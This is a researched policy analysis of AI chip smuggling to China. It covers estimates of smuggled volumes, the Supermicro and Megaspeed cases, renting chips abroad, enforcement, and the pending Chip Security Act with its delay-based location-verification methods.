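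The diversion model starts with 12 cases from indictments and news reports, which together involve about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90% of the H100e total, one involving servers made by the American company Supermicro (141,000 H100e) and the other involving chips imported by the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed (111,000 H100e). The smallest case involves a college student with six A100s.

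Epoch AI first reduces the total, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers arrived, and that anywhere from none to all of Megaspeed's missing chips did. It also applies a general discount for inaccurate reporting, assuming a median accuracy of 80%. It then divides the result by the share of smuggling it thinks has been detected. Its median estimate for this share is about 25%, based partly on estimated detection rates for tax evasion (25%) and corporate fraud (33%). Epoch AI expects the rate to be higher than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat smuggler can also reveal earlier shipments.

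A simple version of this calculation takes the midpoint for both large cases and adds the ten small ones in full, which gives 191,000 H100e. Discounting for inaccurate reporting leaves 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Share of smuggling detected | Implied total in H100e |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.53 million |
| 25% | 612,000 |
| 60% | 255,000 |
| 80% | 191,000 |

Epoch AI's simulation of the same model gives a median of 530,000 H100e and an interval from 180,000 to 1.6 million. The detection rate, which has the least evidence behind it of any input, could account for nearly all of that width. Epoch AI reports its range inconsistently, as 10–80% in the main text and 10–60% in a note.

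Dividing by 25% also multiplies any error in the known cases by four. Whether Megaspeed's missing chips, equivalent to 111,000 H100e, went to China is disputed. In the simple version, the total would be about 430,000 H100e if none of them did and 790,000 if all of them did.

The resale model multiplies the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each sells. The Wall Street Journal counted more than 70 distributors in 2024, and The New York Times found nearly 100 shops that claimed to have restricted chips. Epoch AI assumes there were 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025. For most of the period, it assumes each seller sold between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. It allows for larger sellers during the H20 ban from April to July 2025, when smugglers sold more than $1 billion of chips, according to the Financial Times. Finally, it adds chips that buyers arranged to import without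 going through the market, which it thinks were about 18% of the total.

This model gives a median of 700,000 H100e and an interval from 230,000 to 2.3 million. The high end is so large because the model multiplies two uncertain numbers, the number of sellers and the volume per seller, and both could be high. Epoch AI gives each seller its own variation in sales plus a variation shared by all sellers, because sales volumes rise and fall together when the whole market changes. If the model treated every seller as independent, high and low sales would mostly cancel out and the range would be too narrow.

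Epoch AI combines the models by averaging their simulated results, giving more weight to the diversion model. Averaging produces a narrower interval than either model gives alone. This is justified only if the models tend to make different errors, but they share some evidence. Five cases appear in both datasets, and Epoch AI does not know how many of the chips in the Financial Times report were also in the Supermicro case. The true uncertainty is therefore probably somewhat greater than the published interval suggests.

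### Comparison with earlier estimates

Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made the first of the three main public estimates, which covers 2024. ChinaTalk started from their estimate to make its own, and Epoch AI compares all three.

| Estimate, in H100e | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | | |
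| ChinaTalk | 140,000, taken from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

CNAS estimated about 140,000 chips for 2024 and assumed that about a third were weaker chips such as the A100. ChinaTalk based its figure on that estimate but counted every chip as one H100e, so its figure is higher than CNAS's.

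The type of chip also explains much of the gap between ChinaTalk's and Epoch AI's estimates. Epoch AI's total for the two years is 47% higher in H100e but only 23% higher in chips (466,000 against 378,000). It assumes that smugglers moved about as many Blackwell chips as older ones in 2025, while ChinaTalk assumes a larger share of H100s. The evidence favours Epoch AI's assumption. The Financial Times found that the B200 was the most sought-after and most widely available chip on the grey market, and the Supermicro indictment describes shipments of B200s from April 2025.

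The rough agreement between the three estimates is weak confirmation, because Epoch AI's resale model also borrows from CNAS, including its range for the number of sellers in 2024. The estimates also depend heavily on what prosecutors happen to reveal. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 estimate from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case.

In an interview in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, says the known schemes set a minimum for the total number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI does not treat them as a firm minimum, because courts have not tested most of the allegations and some chips may never have arrived. Epoch AI is right in principle, but it also thinks the true total is almost certainly higher than the known amount. Feldgoise adds that it matters a great deal whether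 50% or 90% of smuggling is still hidden. The total would be twice the known amount if 50% is hidden and ten times if 90% is.

### Supermicro

In the Supermicro case, prosecutors allege that smugglers deceived auditors with fake servers. According to the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion of servers from the manufacturer in 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these servers held about 80,000 chips. The company claimed to be the final user, but prosecutors say it was passing servers on to China. They give a figure only for the roughly three weeks from late April to mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million of servers allegedly went to China. If those servers had the same mix of chips as the rest, they held about 29,000 H100e.

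Supermicro audited the buyer in August 2025. By then, prosecutors allege, the smugglers had shipped the real servers to China and staged thousands of non-working replicas. The smugglers allegedly moved labels and serial-number stickers onto some of the replicas and reused them for a Commerce Department inspection. A surveillance camera recorded the preparations. An auditor who checked the stickers against a list could have concluded that every server was present.

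The buyer's electricity supply would have been harder to fake. Prosecutors say the company could not have stored or used so many servers. Each H100 needs 1.4 kW of IT power and each B200 needs more, so 80,000 chips would need at least 110 MW. An auditor could have asked which data center would supply that power, and why such expensive equipment was still in a warehouse.

Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes an allegation that Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw pressed compliance staff to speed up their review after they had raised concerns. Supermicro says that the alleged conduct violated its policies and that it is cooperating with investigators.

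The courts have settled only part of the case. AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026) reports that Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker, pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to violate export controls. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. The court has moved his trial from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Ron Patel's *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case* (2026). A third defendant, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, is a fugitive. Sun's plea is strong evidence that the scheme existed, but it does not prove the case against Liaw or show that all $2.5 billion of servers reached China.

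### Megaspeed

Megaspeed rents out Nvidia chips from data centers in Southeast Asia. The company imported at least 136,000 chips, worth $4.6 billion, between its founding in 2023 and November 2025, according to Malaysian and Indonesian customs data that Thairath cites from Bloomberg. Nvidia's staff found servers and racks equivalent to about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites, according to a Bloomberg passage that Epoch AI quotes. That is about 50,000 fewer chips than the company imported, a gap of 37%.

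Nvidia said in mid-November 2025 that it had checked and found everything in place. In December it said it had visited more warehouses holding the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it found there. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarises later Bloomberg reporting that casts doubt on these assurances. Nvidia had told American officials that it visited eight data center operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed hardware. It had also told officials that its hardware partners sold Megaspeed 50,000 fewer chips than they actually did.

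If these are the same 50,000 chips, comparing Nvidia's sales figures with its inventory would have shown no gap. The gap appears only when customs records replace the sales figures. Nvidia's records can miss the last sale because server makers sell the finished systems. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, testified that chips probably leaked from its "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

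Timing could explain part of the gap. Malaysian records show that Megaspeed imported at least 17,544 GB300 chips in November 2025. If the total of 136,000 includes these, up to a third of the missing chips may have arrived too recently for Nvidia to have inspected them. The delivery is also a problem because Nvidia says it had banned all sales and shipments to Megaspeed in June. Nvidia's spokesman said the Commerce Department had since allowed the company to send parts and replacement components, but $787 million of new chips are very unlikely to have been spare parts.

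Several earlier checks could have caught the problem. CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that American officials and local police checked Megaspeed in person in June 2025. On another visit, Megaspeed would not let Nvidia's compliance staff look inside some boxes. *Jensen Huang says Nvidia blacklisted Megaspeed because it wouldn't open some boxes* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Huang told senators this was why Nvidia stopped selling to the company. Huang dated the decision to July, while other accounts say June. AsiaOne's *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (2026) reports that Nvidia's top lawyer told Congress the company had reviewed Megaspeed before taking it on as a customer and had seen no cause for concern in its ownership or lack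 of revenue. A monitor would probably have been more concerned about billions of dollars of orders from a new company with no income.

On 8 December 2026, American prosecutors connected Megaspeed to the Supermicro case. They charged Shuwei "Sam" Shao, who runs a Chinese electronics company, with financing Supermicro servers for Megaspeed and its customers and arranging their shipment to China. Shao is believed to be in China and is not in custody. Megaspeed is not a defendant and says its business is lawful. Prosecutors have not accused Nvidia or Huang of taking part, and Huang says Nvidia has found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips. Singapore's police have found no offence but are still investigating, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

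The new charges also complicate Epoch AI's estimate. In April, Epoch AI thought that Megaspeed and the unnamed buyer of Supermicro's servers were separate companies with different suppliers. If some servers passed through both, Epoch AI counted them twice, and its assumed detection rate multiplied the error by four.

### Were smuggled chips gathered into a large cluster?

Epoch AI's central estimate is more than six times the computing power of a 100,000-H100e cluster, and even the low end of its interval is nearly three times. China could therefore have obtained enough chips for such a cluster despite the controls, though the estimate doesn't show whether anyone gathered them in one place.

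Much of the known trade consists of small lots. One seller told The New York Times that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. A cluster of 100,000 H100e made of B200s needs 40,000 chips, so a buyer would have to combine more than 130 orders of 300. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, identified 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. The shipments were worth about $13.4 million in total, an average of $268,000 each. C4ADS also found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted chips as part of larger contracts.

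The largest channels, however, were big enough to supply a cluster. At the pace prosecutors allege for spring 2025, the Supermicro scheme would have moved 100,000 H100e in about ten weeks. The Financial Times reported that one reseller, Gate of the Era, handled almost $400 million of chips during the three months of the H20 ban, which is roughly 18,000 H100e using Epoch AI's conversion for the whole market in that period. In such cases, there is usually little published evidence of where the servers go after they reach China. Prosecutors mention several brokers and customers, including some with ties to the Chinese military, but the public accounts do not give the number of chips each customer received.

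No case on Epoch AI's list involves smuggled chips traced to a cluster of close to 100,000 chips. This is only weak evidence that no such cluster exists, because the evidence on resale comes from sellers and brokers rather than from the data centers that use the chips. A government agency that arranged its own imports would have no reason to advertise on the grey market, where reporters get much of their data.

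ChinaTalk doubts that smuggled chips suit large clusters, because Nvidia would not service them. Large clusters need constant repairs, but smugglers can bring in spare parts as well as chips. ChinaTalk acknowledges that nobody knows how well engineers outside Nvidia can maintain its hardware. Without official service, a smuggled cluster is probably still possible but less efficient.

Gathering the chips in one place would also make them easier to find, because 40,000 B200s need roughly 80 MW of IT power, and a satellite search could detect a site of that size.

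### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can also rent restricted chips over the internet, without moving them. Noah Tan explains in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) that this is legal under American law even when the chips are in the United States. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, has used about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud provider for 15,000 B200s, or about 37,500 H100e. Epoch AI's smuggling estimate excludes all such rentals.

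Rented chips are difficult for a monitor to detect because they are where the records say they are. An inspector who visited the Japanese provider could find all 15,000 chips in their recorded location while a Chinese company was using them. ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million H100e rented abroad is very uncertain because it combines ranges for individual projects with an allowance for undiscovered ones. The largest uncertainty is over a cluster in Johor, Malaysia, that Oracle runs for ByteDance.

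ChinaTalk argues that Chinese companies probably cannot use this capacity for large-scale training because of the delay in sending data over long distances. A reader objected that the delay between China and a foreign data center should not prevent training, and that Chinese restrictions on exporting user data are probably a bigger obstacle. The reader seems to be right about the delay, because the user only has to send data and instructions and collect the finished model. Companies can also move the data without using the internet. Fortune (2025) relays a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives of data, planning to train models there and take them home. Tan also writes that Alibaba and ByteDance have trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

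A better reason for doubt is that the million H100e are spread across many providers and sites. Tan notes that INF Tech's chips are enough to adapt a leading model but far too few to train a new one. This argument is weaker for Tencent, whose single contract covers more than a third of a 100,000-H100e cluster.

The Remote Access Security Act would let the Commerce Department treat remote use of chips as an export. An earlier version stalled in the Senate in 2024, but a revised bill had passed the House by May 2026. If the department then issued rules, cloud companies would have to verify their customers' identities. Tan reports objections that the rules could push foreign data centers towards Chinese chips, and that the United States may learn more by letting Chinese companies rent chips. Cloud companies can monitor what customers run, though they generally say they don't, and American intelligence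 agencies can obtain information from American providers about foreigners abroad. A rented chip at a known address is easier to monitor than a smuggled one, provided someone records its user as well as its owner.

### Who catches smugglers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules. Feldgoise lists its main sources of information as trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' own disclosures and inspections abroad. According to Tan, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, has found that checking hardware exports already strains BIS's resources. BIS would have even less time to check individual customers of cloud companies.

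The Megaspeed investigation was slow for reasons besides a shortage of inspectors. *Commerce halted its Megaspeed probe after Nvidia's lawyer stepped in* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a New York Times report that the Commerce Department stopped its inquiry after Nvidia intervened. In November 2026, the Commerce Department and the Department of Justice (2026), which do not usually comment on open investigations, said in a joint statement that they wanted to correct inaccurate information about the case.

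Even successful investigations tend to find missing chips long after they disappear. In the Supermicro case, Epoch AI notes that the public charges, in March 2026, came long after BIS put a hold on shipments to the suspected buyer. An investigation can correct the record and stop later shipments, but the chips already in China can keep working. Feldgoise thinks that smuggling can't be prevented completely and that the aim should be to break up large smuggling rings.

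Insiders could reveal such rings sooner. The alleged Supermicro scheme needed brokers, a shipping company, executives at the buyer and people to prepare thousands of dummy servers, and any of them could have reported it. As introduced in the Senate in 2025, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would give informants 10% to 30% of the fines resulting from their information. An informant would receive $10 million to $30 million from a $100 million fine, a strong incentive for someone at a server maker or freight company.

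Such rewards are likely to work best outside China. Selling export-controlled chips is legal in China, so buyers and sellers there have less to fear, and informants might face more danger from the authorities. American courts would also struggle to collect a fine from a company with no assets within their reach. A reward scheme could therefore help detect chips leaving the supply chain but reveal little about where they end up.

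## Checking where chips are after delivery

In the smuggling cases, the paperwork listed an address for every server, but months could pass before anyone found out whether the server was still there. Location verification means any method of confirming that a chip is where its owner says it is. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), distinguishes this from checking who has acquired the chips and what they are using them for. A location check can therefore reveal that someone has moved a chip to China, but not that a Chinese company is renting one in Malaysia.

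In the United States, the debate centres on the Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025. Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025) reported that eight representatives from both parties introduced a House version on 15 May. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Cotton's bill would also make exporters report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip or tampered with it.

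### Inspections, attestations and signals

The bill has become less demanding over time. An August 2025 amendment (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) would have required every advanced chip to have a mechanism "that permits location verification" before export. A House committee passed a looser version in March 2026. Its definition, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), also allows a "physical security mechanism" such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. Companies could comply through facility inspections, company attestations or signals from the chip, according to *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

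| Route | Cost | Speed | Intrusiveness | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facility inspection | High, with a new trip for every check | Weeks or months between visits | High, because outsiders enter the building | Strong on the day, if inspectors test the hardware |
| Company attestation | Very low | Immediate | Low | Weak, because it depends on the company's honesty |
| Signal from the chip | Low per chip once the system exists | Seconds, and easy to repeat | Moderate, because the chip must answer an outside server | Strong for the region and weak for the building |

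The alleged Supermicro scheme shows how attestations, inspections and location checks would differ in practice. The buyer had already claimed to be the final user, so another attestation would have done little beyond giving prosecutors another false statement to use. Inspectors allegedly saw replicas with serial-number stickers. The replicas could not have responded to a location check's signal because they lacked the secret key needed to do so. The real servers would have responded too slowly from China or not at all, and a monthly check could have shown this within weeks.

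The signal would have been less useful for checking Megaspeed's explanation that its missing hardware was in warehouses. A chip in a box has no power and can't reply, so somebody would still have had to open the boxes to check.

Rehman criticises the word "periodic" in the committee's text because it does not require inspections to be random or at short notice. An owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it. Rehman calls her analysis a lay reading, but nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

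### How a delay limits the distance

Asher Brass and Onni Aarne proposed a way to verify location by signal in 2024, in IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips*. Their method needs no new hardware, only software and a network of trusted servers at known places, often called landmarks. A check has four steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that the manufacturer stored inside it, and sends the signature back.
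3. The landmark stops the clock and checks the signature against the manufacturer's record for that chip.
4. The landmark converts the elapsed time into a maximum distance.

Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the answer in advance or replay an old one. The signature shows that the reply came from this particular chip and not from another computer nearer the landmark. The last step uses a simple formula:

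Maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light travels 300 km in a millisecond (ms), a thousandth of a second. If a chip's reply arrives 1 ms after the request is sent, the signal has travelled at most 300 km there and back, so the chip is at most 150 km away. This limit holds even if the owner delays the reply, because no signal can travel faster than light.

Light travels through glass fibre at about two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a chip that replies over fibre in 1 ms is within 100 km. A cautious monitor would still use 150 km, because it may not know whether the reply travelled by fibre or by radio, which moves through air at almost the full speed of light.

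How much a given delay proves depends on geography. Leaving aside small islands in the South China Sea, the nearest part of China to Singapore is Hainan, nearly 2,000 km away, while Hanoi is only about 140 km from the Chinese border. The last two columns of the table use the light-speed limit.

| Round trip | Limit at light speed | Limit through fibre | Rules out China from Singapore? | Rules out China from Hanoi? |
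|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 ms | 75 km | 50 km | Yes | Yes |
| 1 ms | 150 km | 100 km | Yes | No |
| 5 ms | 750 km | 500 km | Yes | No |
| 10 ms | 1,500 km | 1,000 km | Yes | No |
| 20 ms | 3,000 km | 2,000 km | No | No |

Replies take longer than the distance alone requires because cables rarely run straight, switches hold messages briefly, and the chip needs time to compute its signature. Each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the upper limit on the chip's distance. Suppose a chip is in Johor, Malaysia, 25 km from a landmark in Singapore. The round trip through a straight fibre would take 0.25 ms. If detours and signing add 2.75 ms, the landmark measures 3 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 450 km. That circle includes Singapore, Kuala Lumpur and part of Sumatra, so the chip could be in Singapore, Malaysia or Indonesia. But the measurement rules out China, which is about 1,500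 km outside the circle, and this is mainly what export enforcers need to know.

A monitor can tighten the limit by sending many challenges and using the fastest reply, because congestion only adds delay. It could also subtract the time the chip takes to sign, but then the limit would depend on the chip never signing faster than it did in the manufacturer's tests.

A fast reply proves that the chip is nearby, but a slow reply may only mean that the network is congested or that the owner is adding delay. The check can therefore confirm that a chip has not left the region, but investigators need other evidence to show that a chip is in China.

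### Narrowing the area with several servers

The reply time to each landmark sets the radius of a circle around that landmark, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of the circles. If three landmarks are each 400 km from the other two, and each receives a reply in 2 ms, the chip is within 300 km of all three.

| Landmarks used | Area where the chip could be |
|---|---|
| One | 283,000 km² |
| Two | 62,000 km² |
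| Three | 21,000 km² |

The second landmark removes more than three quarters of the area, and the third removes two thirds of what is left. The remaining area is about the size of Slovenia, and no point in it is more than about 110 km from its middle. An area that size is small enough to confirm the country if it lies well inside the border, but it could contain many data centers.

Telling neighbouring buildings apart is much harder. If two buildings are 1 km apart, moving a chip from one to the other changes the round trip through fibre by at most 10 millionths of a second. Ordinary variation in network delay can easily exceed that. To confirm which building a chip is in, a monitor would need a landmark inside or right beside that building, or an inspector.

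The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, puts the accuracy of the method at about 50 miles (80 km). A strict limit of 80 km on a chip's distance from a single landmark would require a round trip of about 0.5 ms, which leaves hardly any time for signing and detours. An estimate can be more precise than a strict limit if it assumes that messages take their usual routes at their usual speeds. Such an estimate is useful for sorting a million chips whose owners are mostly honest. If an owner interferes with the network, however, only the strict limit is reliable, and it is usually much less precise.

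Landmarks also have to be near the data centers they check. If the nearest one is 1,000 km away, even a reply over perfectly direct fibre takes 10 ms, which shows only that the chip is within 1,500 km of the landmark. Brass and Aarne do not expect the landmark network to be expensive, and IAPS estimates that it would cost under $1 million for several years.

### Keys, older chips and silence

Although the distance calculation relies on physics, the landmark needs the chip's key to identify it. If someone copied the key to another machine, that machine could answer from the permitted country while the chip worked elsewhere. The landmark would receive a valid signature in time, so the check would pass. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. A smuggler has that access, so the key needs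 much stronger protection than it would against remote hackers alone.

Tee and Happel propose instead to identify a chip by small peculiarities of its hardware. Their prototype recognised chips with up to 100% accuracy, but they tested it only on a small scale. A method that misidentified one chip in 10,000 would probably make no mistakes in a test of a hundred chips, but it would misidentify about 100 in a fleet of a million.

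Cruder interference is easier to notice. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that manipulated delays tend to produce a very wide range of possible locations, sometimes the whole globe. A regulator can use such a result to identify which chips to ask about, but not to locate them.

Many existing chips could join the system. According to AI Frontiers, they already have the hardware to communicate with landmarks, so Nvidia would only need to issue a firmware update, a change to the basic software built into the chip. But the owner has to install the update, and owners of smuggled chips have no reason to. The hundreds of thousands of chips probably already smuggled into China would therefore stay outside the system.

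The committee's text would leave other gaps. It gives the Commerce Department up to a year to impose the requirement, and it applies to chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would not obviously apply to a chip already running abroad that never changed hands. It also would not cover a chip sold to an American buyer who later smuggled it out, unless manufacturers put the mechanism in every chip they made.

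Chips can't respond to location checks until they are installed, which is often months after the sale. Separate tracking devices can cover this period. Crouse (2025), in *US Reportedly Hid Trackers in Shipments to Monitor AI Chips*, relays a Reuters report that American authorities hid such devices in selected shipments of Dell and Supermicro servers, usually in the packaging and sometimes in the servers themselves. These trackers work without the buyer's cooperation or any function in the chip, but they are better suited to investigating particular suspects than to routinely checking every sale.

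The monitor also needs a plan for chips that stop responding to checks, which can happen for innocent reasons such as repairs, power cuts, storage or scrapping. If a monitor checks a million exported chips every month and 2% are unresponsive at any time for such reasons, it would have 20,000 unresponsive chips to explain. If smugglers took 40,000 B200s in one month, enough for a cluster of 100,000 H100e, that number would triple and the increase would be obvious. If they took the same chips over two years, the number would rise by only about 1,700 a month, which could pass for normal variation at first.

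Tracking each chip separately would help, because most chips out for repair come back, while diverted chips do not. A chip that had not responded for six months would be much more suspicious than one that had missed a single check. The owner could then produce the chip, prove that it had been scrapped, or let an inspector look for it. Some data centers stay disconnected from the internet for security reasons. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund notes that the bill would let them use on-site audits instead.

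Brass and Aarne thought regulators might later slow down or lock chips remotely. The Chip Security Act would not require this, so a diverted chip could keep working without answering any challenge. Any penalty would have to fall on the buyer who lost it, such as a ban on further purchases. That could deter a cloud company that expects to buy chips every year, but would do little to deter a front company set up for a single order.

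### CSET's comparison

In October 2026, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. The paper compares five kinds of method: physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, delay measurements and inferring a chip's location from the networks it connects to.

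CSET required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay measurements met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some were also hard to verify or inaccurate. GPS works badly inside data centers because, as Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains, its signals are already faint outdoors, and a large building full of metal and electronics blocks most of what is left.

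The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the cost of the two methods with the number of diverted chips each would be expected to find. Physical inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar in any scenario. The result is therefore unlikely to depend on a particular guess about costs, although anything the model leaves out is missing from every scenario.

A rough calculation shows why signals are cheaper. Suppose an inspection costs $20,000 and takes place once a year for three years. That comes to $6 per chip at a site with 10,000 chips. At a site with 200 chips, about the size of an order on China's grey market, it comes to $300 per chip. If Brass and Aarne's network cost $1 million over the same period and checked a million chips, it would cost $1 per chip at either site, and could check them every day. The true cost would be higher because someone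 would have to follow up on chips that don't respond.

This follow-up is also why some inspectors would still be needed. CSET concludes that the best system would probably combine delay measurements with a small number of physical inspections. Most chips would pass the delay check, and inspectors could concentrate on those that responded slowly or not at all. Feldgoise says delay measurements have serious limitations but expects them to give investigators more leads and raise smugglers' costs. He thinks it is impossible to know how much smuggling the higher costs would deter.

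CSET recommends that the Commerce Department initially let companies use any method that meets all four criteria. Under those criteria, a company's attestation alone would not be enough, even though the bill might allow it.

### Nvidia's fleet software

In December 2025 Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor the performance of their chips across several data centers. Newsroom America reports that the data could indicate which country the chips were in. Nvidia confirmed this to Reuters but would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

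The company went further a year later. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia will require "neoclouds" (companies whose main business is renting out AI chips) outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. The tool will check which Nvidia products a company has and where they are, so that export officials at BIS can audit the results. Nvidia announced this just before Jensen Huang was due to testify in the Senate on 3 December.

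The requirement addresses a weakness, since Megaspeed was a neocloud. But it doesn't cover every kind of buyer, so a company that meant to pass servers on could present itself as something other than a cloud provider. Nvidia also needs a complete list of the chips each customer has received, or it won't know which ones are failing to report. A tool that monitored only the chips on Nvidia's list would have missed the 50,000 that Nvidia's figures for Megaspeed reportedly left out.

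Enforcement would also depend heavily on Nvidia, which profits from the sales. The BIS audits should help, provided officials can compare the tool's data with customs records and don't rely on Nvidia's summary.

### Would it work, and would buyers accept it?

The bill's sponsors said in May 2025 that the technology already existed, and some evidence supports them. That year, Reuters cited two people with direct knowledge of Google's operations who said the company tracks the location of its own AI chips for security. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, a commentary for the conservative Heritage Foundation, writes that developers have demonstrated the delay method on Nvidia H100s. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the main techniques as relatively mature.

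The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia and AMD, disagrees, and in March 2026 called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." The association is right that the existing evidence comes from easier conditions. Google owns the chips it tracks and has no reason to deceive itself, and a demonstration on a few H100s does not show how the method would perform against a smuggler who had months to study the hardware. But "infeasible" seems too strong for a basic version that works with cooperative owners and shows which chips don't respond. The committee's text would also require only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" when the bill becomes law.

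Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the bill, says Nvidia privately agrees that it can be done. He told MIT Technology Review that when technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this." According to Newsroom America, Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request for confirmation. Foster has an interest in the bill, so his account would be weak evidence by itself. Nvidia's later decision to require a location tool for some customers makes his account more credible, although a tool that smugglers can't defeat is harder to make.

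Nvidia's public position on smuggling has also changed. *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026) contrasts two statements by Huang. In May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that a Grace Blackwell system weighs nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. This makes it harder for the company to argue that location checks would find nothing.

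The industry's other main objection is that "complex, costly, and unproven security features" could undermine confidence in American chips, a warning from the association quoted in the June 2026 news report *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. Some companies support the bill, including GeoComply, which sells location checks to online services and might gain customers from it. Hoefer (2025) argues in *Why Tracking The Location Of AI Chips Is a Mirage* that the proposal is not currently viable and could do more harm than good. CSIS, a Washington think tank, sees a risk that buyers would turn to foreign chipmakers outside the reach of American rules.

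China's reaction suggests that the concern about trust is justified. Bloomberg Government's *US Explores Location Trackers for AI Chips, Official Says* (2025) reported that Beijing summoned Nvidia's representatives to discuss American location-tracking efforts and alleged security risks in the H20. The objection came from a government whose companies were lawful customers for that chip. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a similar response in July 2026, when American lawmakers moved to add the Chip Security Act and two other measures to the annual defence bill.

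Supporters reply that the check would not let anyone see what a chip was computing, and that manufacturers and operators already collect far more revealing data. The bill would also require neither a remote off switch nor a mechanism that stops chips from working outside an approved area, as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out. But a foreign buyer can't easily confirm that a firmware update does only what the manufacturer says. The buyer may also worry about later laws. Foster told MIT Technology Review that he plans a stricter bill for the new year, under which an advanced GPU would need a licence to operate and the system would verify it before the chip could connect.

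Some of this suspicion might fade if outsiders could inspect the code that responds to the landmarks. Buyers in allied countries might then accept location checks as a condition of getting the best chips. Chinese buyers have more reason to refuse, and their government wants them to use domestic chips anyway.

### The defence bill

By December 2026 the Chip Security Act was close to becoming law. On 3 December the committee chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding it to the defence bill, along with two other measures on exports to China. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the leaders needed. Lawmakers attach other measures to the defence bill because Congress has passed it every year for more than half a century.

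*US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) reported on 8 December that the House could vote that week on a defense bill with new requirements for businesses to track their chips. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, said the bill would also ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. The licence rule would cover rented chips, which a location check cannot do.

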